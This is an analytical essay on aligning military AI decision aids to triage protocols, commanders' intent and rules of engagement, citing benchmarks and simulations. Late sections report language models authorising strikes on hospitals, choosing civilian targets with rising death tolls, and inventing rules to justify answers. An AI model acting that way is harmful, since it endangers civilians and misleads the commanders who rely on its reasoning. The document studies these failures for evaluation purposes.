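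This flexibility suits people better than software. The chart doesn't define "likely" numerically. Suppose an aid estimates a casualty's chance of survival at 45%. If the threshold is 40%, the aid tags the casualty red and they go to the front of the queue, but if it is 50%, the tag is grey and they wait. Both versions follow SALT. The institution can set the threshold in advance, or the aid can prompt the medic to decide, which brings back the operator's judgement where it matters most.

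The question about minor injuries has a similar gap, though the stakes are lower. North American Rescue describes minor injuries as ones that would heal without treatment and where delay doesn't raise the risk of death. Applying that description requires a prediction, and a casualty with normal vital signs and a small wound over the abdomen could be classed as having minor injuries or not.

### Twenty-two minutes of training at Fort Bragg

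The Army adopted SALT in 2021 in its manual for medical platoons. This was a fairly small change, because SALT's categories build on the delayed, immediate, minimal and expectant groups that militaries have used since the Korean War. Nonmedical soldiers still get no formal SALT training before deployment, though they may often reach casualties first in a large war.

In *Addressing the Triage Training Gap*, Kelly (2026) tested a 22-minute training video about SALT. Between January and May 2025, 128 nonmedical soldiers at Fort Bragg categorised the casualties in 15 written scenarios, watched the video, and then went through the same scenarios again. In the table below, a critical error is one that risks death or permanent harm.

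| Outcome | Before the video | After the video |
|---|---|---|
| Correct category | 48.3% | 82.1% |
| Overtriage | 28.0% | 9.9% |
| Undertriage | 10.8% | 6.1% |
| Critical error | 12.9% | 1.9% |

At these rates, soldiers triaging 50 casualties would assign 41 correct categories instead of 24, and make one critical error instead of six or seven. About 93% of the soldiers improved.

The study had no control group, so some of the gain may come from seeing the scenarios a second time, although nobody told the soldiers the right answers. They also took the second test straight away, on paper and without stress, so the study can't show how much they would remember months later under fire. But their final accuracy falls within the 75% to 83% that earlier studies of brief SALT training found, which makes it less likely that practice alone explains the gain.

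An aid that copied the soldiers as they were before the video would have put about half of the casualties in the wrong category. DARPA's approach for small units with little medical training is to copy a group of experts, but the Army already has a written protocol that it can print, teach and correct.

The soldiers also learned SALT's facts better than they applied them. After the video, they answered 98.0% of the general knowledge questions and 96.6% of the questions on global sorting correctly, yet they still miscategorised more than one casualty in six. An aid could help them apply what they had learned. In a companion analysis under the same main title, Kelly, Haller and colleagues (2026) studied written comments from 117 of the soldiers. Many valued SALT as a shared language for handing casualties over to medics. Some remained uneasy about declaring a casualty expectant, and one didn't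 know how to tell one category from the next.

### Giving the protocol to a language model

The ALIGN software, which steers a language model towards a person's profile, can also steer it towards a protocol. In *Aligning a Large Language Model Protocol-Based Medical Triage Decision Making* (2025), Veenhuis, Bray and colleagues tried this at Kitware with three protocols, SALT, START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment) and BCD Sieve. START, the most widely used protocol, relies on breathing, circulation and consciousness. BCD Sieve is a British military protocol that relies heavily on vital signs.

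The team took 1,000 casualties from a synthetic population with the demographics of the US Army and injuries typical of past wars. Pulse, a simulator of human physiology, modeled each casualty's first 15 minutes after injury. An algorithm then applied each protocol to the simulated vital signs, and the resulting tags served as the correct answers. The language model received only a short written description of the casualty and had to choose one of four tags: immediate, delayed, minimal or expectant.

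In the zero-shot version, the model's instructions contained either one protocol or none. The few-shot version added examples, each with a description, the correct tag and an explanation. Without a protocol, the model's tags did not closely match any of the three protocols and erred towards less severe categories, with more green and yellow tags than red. Including any of the protocols improved the match, and adding examples improved it further. START with examples gave the best match. This may be because START leaves the least to judgement, but BCD Sieve is also mostly physiological and did less well.

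The examples also led the model to mark more yellow casualties as red under SALT and BCD Sieve. Veenhuis and colleagues suspect that their examples included too few yellow cases. In the field, this overtriage would be harmful because casualties wrongly tagged red would compete with true red casualties for the same surgeons. A review by Frykberg, cited by Lerner and colleagues, found that outcomes in mass-casualty incidents worsen almost in proportion to overtriage.

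A language model may be the right tool for only part of the job. Hagiwara, Nonaka and colleagues (2025), in *Syn-STARTS*, generated 2,000 written START cases and used an ordinary program to check each tag against the recorded breathing, pulse and response to commands. A designer could divide an aid in the same way, using a language model to extract the signs from a medic's spoken or written description and fixed code to apply the rule, so that the model could not misapply it. For SALT, the code could handle everything except the two judgement questions.

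Hagiwara's team also had six language models tag the cases. Each model had its own pattern of mistakes, such as confusing immediate casualties with delayed ones. The models are old by now, the newest being Claude Opus 4, but the tests still show that a single accuracy figure depends partly on which casualties the testers chose. GPT-4's accuracy fell when the test set contained equal numbers of all four tags instead of the mix in an existing benchmark.

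All of these tests gave the software a clean description. In the field, an aid may have to identify a casualty's signs itself, and if it gets them wrong, applying the protocol perfectly won't help. Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage*, faced this problem with robots in DARPA's Triage Challenge, which is separate from ITM. The robots' sensors often returned no reading, so the team added a Bayesian network, a model that links signs by probability, and filled it with rules from three emergency experts. For instance, if a camera detects an amputated leg, the network raises the probability of severe bleeding.

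Across 20 casualties, the share of signs that the system assessed correctly rose from 14% to 53%, mostly because it attempted 171 of 180 possible assessments instead of 55. Accuracy on attempted assessments rose only from 46% to 56%. An aid that applied SALT exactly to these assessments would still produce many wrong tags.

### Three protocols on the same casualties

The choice of protocol matters because different protocols can give the same casualty different tags. Clipp, Webb and colleagues (2025) compared START, SALT and BCD Sieve in *Evaluation of Triage Tagging Protocols Using a Synthetic Dataset*, the companion study to Kitware's language-model test. They applied all three to the full synthetic population of 10,000, except for about 15% whom Pulse couldn't simulate, mainly because of obesity. BCD Sieve produced more yellow tags, and SALT produced more green ones because its question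 about minor injuries doesn't always follow the vital signs.

The simulation ran for another 45 minutes after triage, and the casualties tagged under SALT had the highest survival. The difference came from first aid, so this is not the comparison of outcomes that supporters of protocols want. SALT includes bleeding control, airway positioning and needle decompression of the chest. BCD Sieve omits needle decompression, and START, as the team coded it, left bleeding untreated. In Kitware's *In The Moment* triage data, limb injuries make up 49.4% of the total and 52% of those involve haemorrhage, so about a quarter of all injuries under START were untreated limb bleeds. A real medic who uses START would presumably still apply a tourniquet.

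Nobody in the simulation received any treatment after the first 15 minutes, whether tagged red or yellow, so the tags themselves could not affect who lived. The study gives a good reason to equip responders with a tourniquet and a needle, but it doesn't show that SALT sorts casualties better than START. Clipp and colleagues acknowledge that the strict coding of START and the assumption that needles would always be available are limitations of the study.

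The protocols also give different results for real patients. Lerner and colleagues review an analysis of 1,144 trauma patients in which START identified 85% of the critically injured and Triage Sieve, a relative of BCD Sieve, only 45%. They correctly excluded similar shares of patients without critical injuries, 86% and 89%. Two aids could therefore each follow their protocol perfectly and still classify many critically injured patients differently.

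Accuracy against a protocol also does not guarantee that the protocol is right. After a train crash in 2002, researchers compared the START categories of 132 patients with their outcomes and found that responders had categorised 48% correctly and overtriaged 49%. Those figures reflect both START's faults and mistakes in using it, which are hard to separate without an independent standard. When SALT's designers published it, they acknowledged that no accepted measure of a correct triage decision existed and that nobody had validated SALT. At Fort Bragg, too, accuracy meant agreement with answers based on SALT, whose content six medical experts had checked.

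### Which protocol counts as doctrine

An American designer who wants the aid to follow doctrine now has more than one triage protocol to choose from. In June 2025, the Committee on Tactical Combat Casualty Care (CoTCCC), which writes the US military's guidelines for first aid in combat, published a different method in *Supplement A (Triage in TCCC) to TCCC Guidelines*. Responders first treat immediate threats to life and separate urgent casualties from the rest. They then sort everyone into urgent, priority and routine, which match the categories for requesting evacuation. CoTCCC's *TCCC Guidelines 2026* (2026) refer medics to this supplement.

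The methods differ most clearly on a casualty who is unlikely to survive.

| Guidance | Where this casualty goes |
|---|---|
| START | Black, the same category as the dead |
| SALT | Grey, a separate expectant category |
| CoTCCC supplement | Routine, the same category as the lightly injured |
| JSOM's *2025 Ranger Medic Handbook* (2025) | A separate expectant category, alongside urgent and priority |

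A soldier trained in SALT who sees "routine" on a screen could easily mistake a dying casualty for a lightly wounded one. A designer can prevent this with a clearer label, but must first notice that the two documents categorize casualties differently.

CoTCCC made the change because responders rarely used formal triage tools with coloured tags and five categories. *Triage in Action* (2025) reviewed recent military mass-casualty events and found that responders hadn't used these tools in 93% of them. They preferred to divide casualties quickly into urgent and not urgent. JSOM's *ATP-P 11th Ed*, a handbook for special operations medics, tells them, "Don't waste time with formal triage tools."

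Experienced medics seem to have judged protocols like SALT too slow for real use, which is a problem for anyone who wants to align an aid to SALT. Software can remember the steps and do the sorting, which might weaken the objection, but the medic must still examine the casualty and may have to enter the findings. The simpler method also has little evidence behind it. In September 2025, a military medical committee was encouraging research laboratories to test it, according to the Joint Trauma System's *CoERCCC 03 04 Sep 2025 Meeting Highlights* (2025).

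### Two casualties with the same tag

SALT is one of the protocols that would leave the soldier and the prisoner in the evacuation case tied. Both would probably fail one of the four checks, and if the medic thinks both are likely to survive, both get a red tag. Lerner and colleagues acknowledge that some red-tagged patients need treatment sooner than others, and that deciding whom to transport first needs further work.

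The survival question is also partly circular here. A's chance of survival is 60% with the seat and 40% without it, while B's is 75% with it and 35% without it. If "likely" means more than 50%, each casualty is immediate with the seat and expectant without it, so the medic can't assign the categories without first deciding who gets the seat, which the categories were supposed to help decide. If the medic counts the seat as available to both, both are immediate. Raising the threshold to 65% would break the tie by making A expectant while B stays immediate, but then the choice of threshold determines who gets the seat.

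Supporters of protocols can reply that SALT limits judgement without claiming to eliminate it. Nothing on the chart concerns a casualty's uniform, unit or moral merit, which is consistent with the Geneva rule on priority of treatment. A loyal medic can't move a lightly wounded friend ahead of a bleeding prisoner and still follow SALT. Loyalty can enter only through a tie or a biased answer to one of the judgement questions. An aid aligned to that medic's profile could apply that loyalty to every casualty.

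This seems right, though ties may be common when fifty people are sorted into five categories. An institution could add a rule for breaking them. The Sacco Triage Method, one of the nine systems that SALT's designers examined, already uses a computer to give each casualty a numerical priority based on vital signs and available resources. Its creators found in simulations that it would save more people than START, but the same panel of experts helped build and test the method. Assessing each patient took about 45 seconds, compared with 30 for START.

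A rule that gives the helicopter seat to whoever gains most from it would favour B, unless the medic corrects the survival estimates after watching A get worse. If the aid accepts such corrections, the medic can get A the seat by entering any figure below 20% for A's chance of survival without it. The aid cannot tell whether the medic based that figure on clinical judgement or loyalty.

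## Aligning the aid to the commander's intent

SALT leaves the soldier and the prisoner tied. One possible source of a threshold to separate them is the purpose of the operation. An aid aligned to the commander's intent would recommend whatever best serves the result the commander wants, even where the protocol doesn't settle the choice or the plan no longer makes sense.

### Purpose, key tasks and end state

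Intent is central to mission command, the US Army's approach to command, in which the commander sets the goal and subordinates decide how to reach it. The Department of the Army's *Mission Command* (2019) traces the idea to Prussian officers who rethought their methods after Napoleon defeated them at Jena. They concluded that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. The Army gives similar reasons today. No plan covers everything, and no single person can keep up with all the decisions that combat requires.

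A statement of intent can have three parts. The purpose is the reason for the operation and how it helps the higher commander. Key tasks are the things the force as a whole must do, such as controlling a piece of ground. The end state is the situation the commander wants afterwards for friendly troops, the enemy, the terrain and civilians. For example, a company might have to guard a river crossing overnight. The purpose might be to let the rest of the brigade withdraw over the river, the key task to keep enemy vehicles off the bridge, and the end state an intact brigade on the far bank. Soldiers would probably remember this as "hold the crossing until dawn".

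The Army wants a commander's intent to be easy to remember. Commanders should write it themselves, in no more than a brief paragraph, and soldiers two levels down should understand it. In April 1864, Ulysses S. Grant told William Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's army and damage the Confederacy's resources for war, and left the method to him. Sherman replied with a plan and added that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general. Grant's letter, as the Army quotes it, doesn't mention that task, which Sherman had worked out from Grant's purpose.

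Subordinates also have a duty that the Army calls disciplined initiative. They follow their orders until the orders no longer suit the situation, and then act on their own to achieve the commander's intent. If there is time, they should first tell the commander what they propose to do. If they can't reach the commander, or an opportunity is about to pass, they must depart from the order. They must still stay within the intent and consider whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting coordination with other units.

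### Why an aid might follow intent

Soldiers can still act on the commander's intent when the plan has failed. The Army's example is the invasion of Sicily in July 1943, when strong winds scattered 3,400 American paratroopers far from their drop zones. They were supposed to form a buffer ahead of the landings from the sea. Instead, small groups attacked whatever they found, cut communication lines and set up roadblocks, and the highest German estimates put their numbers at ten times the real figure. An aid tied to the original plan would have been little use to the paratroopers. A profile of each man would have shown how much risk he tolerated, but not the purpose of the mission.

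Intent also carries the authority of the chain of command, unlike a medic's affiliation value. Each commander's intent should fit within that of the commander two levels up, so many aids could recommend different actions that serve the same goal. At the crossing, a planning aid might recommend keeping a reserve near the bridge while a targeting aid ranks the enemy's bridging equipment first.

An aid aligned to the commander's intent still follows one person's judgement, although that person outranks the operator. But the commander has stated the aim openly, so others can question it, whereas ITM's researchers infer an operator's profile from answers to probes.

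### Turning a paragraph into settings

The simplest way to give software an intent is to state it in words. *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (Jensen and Kwon, 2025) suggests that a soldier could give a swarm of drones an objective, a wider purpose, limits and preferences, and get back an estimated chance of success. This would work only if the soldier and the algorithm shared points of reference. Officers acquire theirs through map exercises, wargames and the study of old battles. Jensen and Kwon want the Army to keep a comparable inventory as data.

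In *Synthesized Command & Control*, a 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University argue that a human who only approves the final strike is involved too late, because software may already have positioned forces and ranked targets. They propose building the commander's intent into the software beforehand, as constraints on what it may do and weights on how it ranks options.

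The proposal borrows its mathematics from signal processing. It treats the commander's intent, policy limits and long-term objectives as low frequencies because they change slowly, and the system's quick reactions to local events as high frequencies. A weighting function, W(f), preserves the low frequencies and strengthens or weakens the high ones to suit the context, roughly as a stereo equaliser adjusts treble. Applying W(f) to the system's own tendencies, A(f), gives its actual behaviour, S(f).

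Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone is watching the bridge when an enemy truck drives away from it. The software scores chasing the truck at 0.8 and staying at 0.5, so without guidance it would recommend the chase. If holding the bridge has a weight of 1 and fleeting opportunities have a weight of 0.4, the weighted scores are 0.32 for the chase and 0.5 for staying, so the drone stays.

Everything here depends on the 0.4, but Annett and Giordano don't explain how to get such a number from a commander's paragraph. They also don't say where "slow" ends and "fast" begins, or what should happen when two slow elements conflict. They use S(f) for the system's behaviour in their text but for a set of supervisory constraints in the caption to their diagram. According to that caption, influence shifts towards the autonomous response as conditions become more dynamic, so intent might count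 for less in the kind of confusion it is meant to deal with. They report no test of the model and are still developing it, using fuzzy logic to represent control that is partly human and partly automatic.

The proposal is clearer about who gains authority, which moves from the person deciding in the moment to those who design and calibrate the system. Responsibility expands to cover their choices. At the crossing, whoever entered 0.4 decided that the drone would stay. Authority can also move unintentionally. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that an AI agent that looks for information unprompted gains decision rights, because its choice of sources determines what the commander has to reason with.

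### Experiments that start from a stated aim

Language models can already run a simulated mission from a short description. In *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), which used three language models, one plain-language instruction launched a search by several drones, and they found the incident in 95.7% of 255 simulated missions. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) tested six models on four kinds of swarm mission. Long missions ran reliably only when the models acted through tools with strictly defined inputs, and automatic guardrails also helped. Models that produced more text weren't consistently more successful.

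In *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*, Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) simulated a more military setting, a checkpoint with four gates, guarded by drones, ground vehicles and other robots. When a user entered a command, the software retrieved the three most relevant rules from a database, along with data such as each machine's position and battery level. A language model then drafted a decision. A second component, the JudgeLLM, checked the draft against the rules before anything moved, and later checked that the move had happened. The scenarios ranged from routine operations to several events at once, and some requests broke the rules.

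All four models were small enough to run on a desktop processor, because a unit in the field may have no connection to a data centre. The smallest, Gemma-2B, was the most reliable, with a 100% success rate and a delay of 4.17 seconds. However, the judge was the same model with different instructions, so it could overlook the same problems as the planner.

Solanki's team also uses "intent" to mean something closer to an order. "Send a drone to monitor the north gate" names a task but gives no purpose. In another of their examples, a user asks to send every asset to the east gate, and the model avoids doing so because a rule requires at least one at each gate. That rule is a sensible default, but if the whole attack is coming through the east gate, an officer who knew what the checkpoint was for might send everything there. The experiment measures compliance with rules and doesn't show whether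 a model would identify the exception.

*ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark based on military doctrine, suggests that such exceptions are the harder part. The models it tested were more reliable at identifying constraints stated in a scenario than at resolving ambiguity or weighing competing values, and some invented rules to justify their answers. Newer models may well do better, but the improvement is difficult to measure because there is no reference answer to score a plan against. According to *IFPV* (2026), checks by language models may establish only that a plan reads plausibly, so its planning system runs plans through a detailed combat simulation instead. The simulated results still have to be scored by some measure, and a measure such as enemy casualties can mislead, since a company could inflict heavy casualties and still lose the crossing. *WARBENCH* (2026) warns that software that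 maximises enemy casualties or captured ground may repeat the old errors of attrition warfare.

### What the commander leaves out

Commanders leave gaps in their intent on purpose, because more detail would take away the freedom that mission command gives subordinates. An order to "hold the crossing until dawn" doesn't specify how many casualties are acceptable, or what to do if the brigade finishes crossing at three in the morning. The aid's designers have to fill such gaps or let the model fill them, and either way the aid follows something the commander never wrote.

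The intents of two levels of command can also conflict. Suppose the captain's intent is to hold the bridge and the colonel's is to protect the withdrawal. The enemy starts to cross at a ford upstream, and half the company would now be more useful there. Under Army doctrine, a lieutenant at the bridge should consider what furthers the higher commander's intent, and should call the captain first if there is time. An aid could follow the same rule. But the captain's software would then recommend against the captain's intent because of how it interpreted the colonel's, and if that interpretation was wrong, the company would have weakened its defense of the bridge without helping the withdrawal.

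The duty to depart from orders is also hard to build into an aid. If a designer makes "keep a platoon on the bridge" a hard constraint, the aid can't recommend leaving, even after the last friendly truck has crossed. Encoding only the purpose avoids this, but the aid must then recognise when the situation has changed enough to justify abandoning an order. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) assesses whether machines can meet the principles of mission command, and for several principles it answers "Yes and No", depending on the machine's role and the context.

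Another argument is that AI will make intent less necessary. In a paper summarised in *Mission Command*, a list of research topics from the Army's training command (T2COM), Captain Stephanie Albanese warns that senior commanders who see the same live data as their subordinates may stop leaving decisions to them. Shared data weakens the case for intent only while the connection works, and an enemy will try to cut it.

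A defender of intent can reply that a lieutenant reads the same short paragraph and may also misunderstand it. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* describes misalignment as first of all a problem between humans. It quotes the American strategist John Boyd, who compared the German version of mission command to a contract in which the subordinate agrees to serve the superior's intent and the superior agrees to leave wide freedom in how to do it. Armies don't expect that contract to cover every case between humans, so it would be odd to require it to do so when one party is software.

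This is a fair reply, but software may lack the help that lieutenants have in resolving the ambiguity. Boyd thought the German system worked because its officers had so much in common that they could leave a lot unstated. A lieutenant can also ask questions, which is why the Army prefers commanders to deliver their intent face to face. A language model may have learned a lot of military history, but it hasn't trained with this captain. An aid could also repeat the same misreading in every platoon that uses it, whereas a lieutenant's misreading affects only one. Designers could reduce the risk by copying Sherman's reply to Grant. Before the operation, the aid would restate the intent and show what it would recommend in a few awkward cases, and the commander would correct it.

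### Judging a plan before anyone has tried it

Even if an aid understands the intent, the commander needs reason to believe that its plan will achieve it. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, explains why a good track record isn't enough. It distinguishes puzzles, such as identifying a tank in an image, which have a right answer that someone can check, from mysteries, such as whether a course of action will work, which more data may not resolve. Even the outcome doesn't show whether the plan was sound, since a failed plan may have been the best one available, and a successful plan may have rested on a spurious correlation.

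Pfaff's example is Grant's Vicksburg campaign of 1863. Grant went against accepted principles by leaving his supply lines behind, and he took the city. Sherman hadn't seen that this was possible, and neither man had an independent way to estimate the odds. Pfaff concedes that the move may have been a gamble under political pressure. An aid aligned to the doctrine of the time would probably have advised against it, while one aligned to Grant's intent might have proposed it without being able to show it would work.

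Pfaff recommends judging how well the whole arrangement of people, software and data fits its environment, using three groups of measures:

- *Representation:* whether the system gives an accurate picture at the right level of detail and makes its uncertainty visible.
- *Inference:* whether its explanations are plausible, consistent and useful for action.
- *Output and adaptation:* whether it leads to good decisions and improves with feedback.

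Staffs would rescore the measures each cycle and watch the trend. The system would also need to encode what counts as a good outcome, along with material, legal and ethical limits, because sensors may not detect these.

These measures are more useful for a long campaign than for a single night's bridge crossing. Staff officers can't fully score a decision until they have carried it out, and a company that loses the crossing has no second cycle in which to use the scores. Some scores also depend on the judgement they should be testing, such as how much risk the commander will accept. Pfaff acknowledges both limits and argues that a force needs only a better fit than its enemy's. People who hand more of their thinking to the aid may also stop noticing when its output departs from the commander's intent. If the same people do the scoring, their scores may not show the departure.

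### The evacuation seat and the crossing

In the evacuation case, suppose the commander's intent is to hold the crossing until dawn, and the people who configure the aid decide that returning soldiers to duty serves this intent. Assume that half of the soldiers who survive wounds like A's will fight again, and that B, as a prisoner, will not. The aid scores each option as the expected number of survivors plus w times the expected number of returns to duty, where w is a weight. All the numbers are invented.

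| Who gets the seat | Expected survivors | Expected returns to duty | Score if w = 1 | Score if w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, soldier of the medic's own unit | 0.95 | 0.30 | 1.25 | 1.85 |
| B, wounded prisoner | 1.15 | 0.20 | 1.35 | 1.75 |

The recommendation changes from B to A when w exceeds 2, that is, when each return to duty counts for more than two extra survivors. The commander's sentence doesn't give a value for w.

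The commander's intent does supply a deadline, which changes the answer again. A is badly wounded and won't be back by dawn. If only returns before dawn count, both options score zero for returns, and B gets the seat no matter how heavily returns are weighted.

Another casualty, C, is a machine-gunner with a dislocated shoulder that the medic can't put back. C will survive either way and, if flown out, has an 80% chance of being back at the gun before dawn. Without counting C's survival, sending C scores 0.40 + 0.35 + 0.8w, or 0.75 + 0.8w, against 1.15 for sending B, so sending C scores higher when w is above 0.5. An aid that applied the intent literally could give the seat to C, the only casualty whose survival doesn't depend on it.

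The commander's purpose can't settle the priority alone, partly because the aid needs a medical judgement about survival before it can apply that purpose. The purpose must also stay within the law of war and the rules of engagement, which the Department of the Army expects commanders to uphold. A bonus for returning to duty is hard to reconcile with the Geneva rule on priority of treatment. Commanders' responsibility for the health and morale of their own troops doesn't override that rule, though one might cite that responsibility in A's favour.

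The commander's intent has a more legitimate role earlier in the evening, when the commander decides how many flights to risk. If a second helicopter can arrive in time, A and B both get seats, and the expected number of survivors rises to 0.60 + 0.75 = 1.35, more than either ranking of them could achieve with one seat. The commander can weigh that gain against the danger to the crew and the defence of the bridge, and the medic can then fill the available seats on medical grounds.

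## Aligning the aid to the rules of engagement

An aid can first check which options the rules of engagement (ROE) allow, then assess which of those best serves the commander's intent. Many of the rules are easier to put into software than an intent like "hold the crossing until dawn", because they depend on things a program can look up, such as the area, the weapon or the approval level. But at close range, whether a soldier may fire often depends on whether a stranger means to attack, which a program can't look up.

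### Standing rules and mission rules

The Secretary of Defense approves standing rules of engagement that cover all US military operations outside US territory. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter of a US Army legal handbook, describes the 2005 version, which was still current when the handbook came out. Commanders at every level add rules for their own missions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require these to comply with the law of war and with the rules of more senior commanders, so a captain can tighten a general's rules but can't loosen them.

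The standing rules have two defaults. Some weapons and tactics stay restricted until the President, the Secretary of Defense or a theatre commander permits them. Commanders may generally use any others available to them until someone adds a restriction. When an aid finds no entry for a weapon, it therefore has to check which default applies before treating the weapon as allowed or forbidden.

Commanders can also set a weapons control status, most often in air defence. Under "weapons hold", units may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they haven't identified as friendly. Many missions also require positive identification of a target, which means reasonable certainty that it is a legitimate military target.

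If the proper authority has declared a force hostile, American units may attack its members for belonging to it, unless those members are surrendering or are too wounded or sick to fight. They may attack anyone else only in response to a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack on American forces or on people they have orders to protect, or the use of force to obstruct their mission. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force. "Imminent" doesn't have to mean immediate, and troops at any level may judge whether force is imminent from all the facts they know at the time.

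Mission rules never remove a unit commander's right and duty to defend the unit, although the commander may limit how individual members defend themselves. Programming "weapons hold" as an absolute bar would therefore be wrong, because a platoon under fire may shoot back. Every such limit needs an exception for self-defence, and applying that exception often depends on someone's judgement of hostile intent. The law of war has no equivalent exception, so a unit defending itself still may not deliberately attack civilians.

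### A car that ignores the signals

Suppose a patrol is running a road checkpoint. The mission rules and numbers in this example are invented. Nobody has declared any local force hostile, so the soldiers may shoot at people only in self-defence. If there is time, they should first try a sign, then lights, then a flare. If a car turns round and flees, they need the company commander's approval to shoot at its tyres, because stopping it would serve the mission rather than self-defence.

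A car comes towards them at 60 km/h. The driver passes the sign, ignores the lights and doesn't slow down for a flare at 150 metres. The car will reach the barrier in nine seconds.

| Question | What the aid can do |
|---|---|
| Is the car inside the checkpoint's control zone? | Settle it from the car's position |
| Have the soldiers given every warning? | Settle it, if someone or something logs each warning |
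| May they shoot at the tyres if the car flees? | Settle it: only with the company commander's approval |
| Does the driver belong to a declared hostile force? | Settle it here, because there is no such force; otherwise present the evidence |
| Does the driver show hostile intent? | Present the speed, distance, warnings and any reports |
| How much force does a decisive response require? | Present the options and show who else is nearby |

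The aid can also calculate stopping distances and times. A driver who takes one second to react and then brakes hard needs about 37 metres to stop. An inattentive driver and an attacker might look the same until the car is that close, and by then the soldiers have about two seconds before it reaches them. A large bomb could kill them from further away, so they may not be able to wait that long.

Probabilities also help, but only to a limited extent. Suppose one approaching car in 1,000 is an attack, every attacker ignores the signals, and 2% of ordinary drivers also ignore them because they are tired, frightened or have bad brakes. The probability that a car ignoring the signals is an attack is then 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.02), or about 5%. If a reliable report of a car bomb raises the initial one in 1,000 to one in 50, that probability rises to about 50%.

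The soldier can't determine from either percentage whether the driver has shown hostile intent, because the definition doesn't include a threshold. SALT doesn't set one for "likely to survive" either, but here a wrong answer can get a family or a patrol killed. A software designer who makes the screen turn red at 10% is in effect setting a new rule of engagement without the authority to do so.

Soldiers have often read these situations wrongly. According to GPPi (2017), a think tank in Berlin, troops in Afghanistan killed civilians who came too close to checkpoints or convoys, ran away, or were tending irrigation ditches, because the troops took this behaviour as a sign of imminent attack. One investigator it cites called the American use of self-defence and hostile intent "one of the main drivers" of civilian casualties in 2011 and 2012. An aid that learned from those soldiers' decisions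 would probably repeat their mistakes. Showing soldiers how rarely a car that failed to stop had turned out to be an attack might have prevented some of these mistakes, if anyone had collected the figures.

Proportionality also requires judgement, and it has two meanings. In self-defence, American forces may use more intense force than the attacker did, but its nature, duration and scope should not exceed what a decisive response requires. Under the law of war, the civilian harm that a commander expects from an attack must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. An aid can count the passengers in the back seat, but there is no agreed formula for weighing harm to them against the patrol's safety.

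Commanders sometimes express part of this judgement as a number. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, cites a report that in Afghanistan in 2008, an urban strike estimated to kill 35 civilians needed approval from as high as the Secretary of Defense. Software can easily compare an estimate with 35, but the estimate itself is much less certain, and an error of one or two deaths can change who decides.

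### Knowing a rule and acting on it

*ARMOR 2025* tests language models on the rules with 519 multiple-choice questions, each with three options. Claude, GPT and Gemini models drafted the questions from the Pentagon's law of war manual, a Marine Corps training text on rules of engagement and the military's ethics regulation, and people then checked them against the sources. The researchers tested 21 models without any special prompting. Average accuracy ranged from 81.1% for Mistral 7B to 95.4% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, compared with about 33% for guessing. The best models did well on weapons control status and positive identification, but less well on the treatment of detainees and on moral reasoning.

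Some of these questions are very different from those soldiers face at a checkpoint. One concerns an official's duty to report whether a senior officer's financial disclosure has been reviewed. Another concerns how much force a unit may use in self-defence, but it starts from the premise that the unit has identified hostile intent, which the soldiers at the checkpoint have to work out. High scores are good evidence that a model can recall a rule once someone has described the situation in the rule's own terms.

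*WARBENCH* is closer to operational use because the model has to draft a course of action. Its 136 scenarios come from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. In many of them the law limits a tactically attractive option, for instance because the enemy is using human shields or has placed a military objective beside a protected building. Three military lawyers turned the legal principles into checklists, which three language models used to grade the answers. The researchers tested nine models in January and February 2026.

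| Model | Identified the legal constraint | Complied with the law | Refused to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.4% | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 84.1% | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.3% | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 75.4% | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.1% | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.2% | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 28.7% | 35.0% | 1.5% |
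| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.4% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

The figures in the first two columns fall together, and the researchers conclude that most violations happened because the model did not recognise that a legal limit applied. Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of the violations and attacks on protected sites for 27%. The larger models tended to misjudge proportionality in difficult cases, while the smallest often authorised strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that they were protected.

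The bottom three rows show the kind of small model that a unit cut off from a data centre would have to use. Compressing those models further made them much worse. Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell from 31.0% to 7.5% when the researchers stored its weights at 4-bit precision.

The order at the top is less certain, because Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 were also the three graders. The checklists seem to have kept the grading reasonably sound. In a check on 27 scenarios, five models using the checklists agreed with human experts 88.9% of the time on average, compared with 71.1% when the models relied on their own legal judgement. This is encouraging for rule-aligned aids in general, because it suggests software applies a legal principle more reliably after lawyers have broken it into specific questions.

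Drinkall's study let models act over a longer period. In each simulation, the same model ran six invented countries, which faced an air conflict for 14 turns. Each country could take three actions per turn from a list of 30. Fifteen of the actions were strikes on military targets, civilian targets such as a hospital or refugee camp, or dual-use targets such as a bridge or power station, which both soldiers and civilians depend on. The study ran 30 simulations with each model.

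| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian target | Average civilian strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 |

These strikes were a small share of the roughly 250 actions available in each simulation, but rarity does not make a strike on a refugee camp lawful. The models also chose strikes with higher expected death tolls as the crisis went on. For civilian and dual-use targets, the average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test of one decision at a time would have missed this increase.

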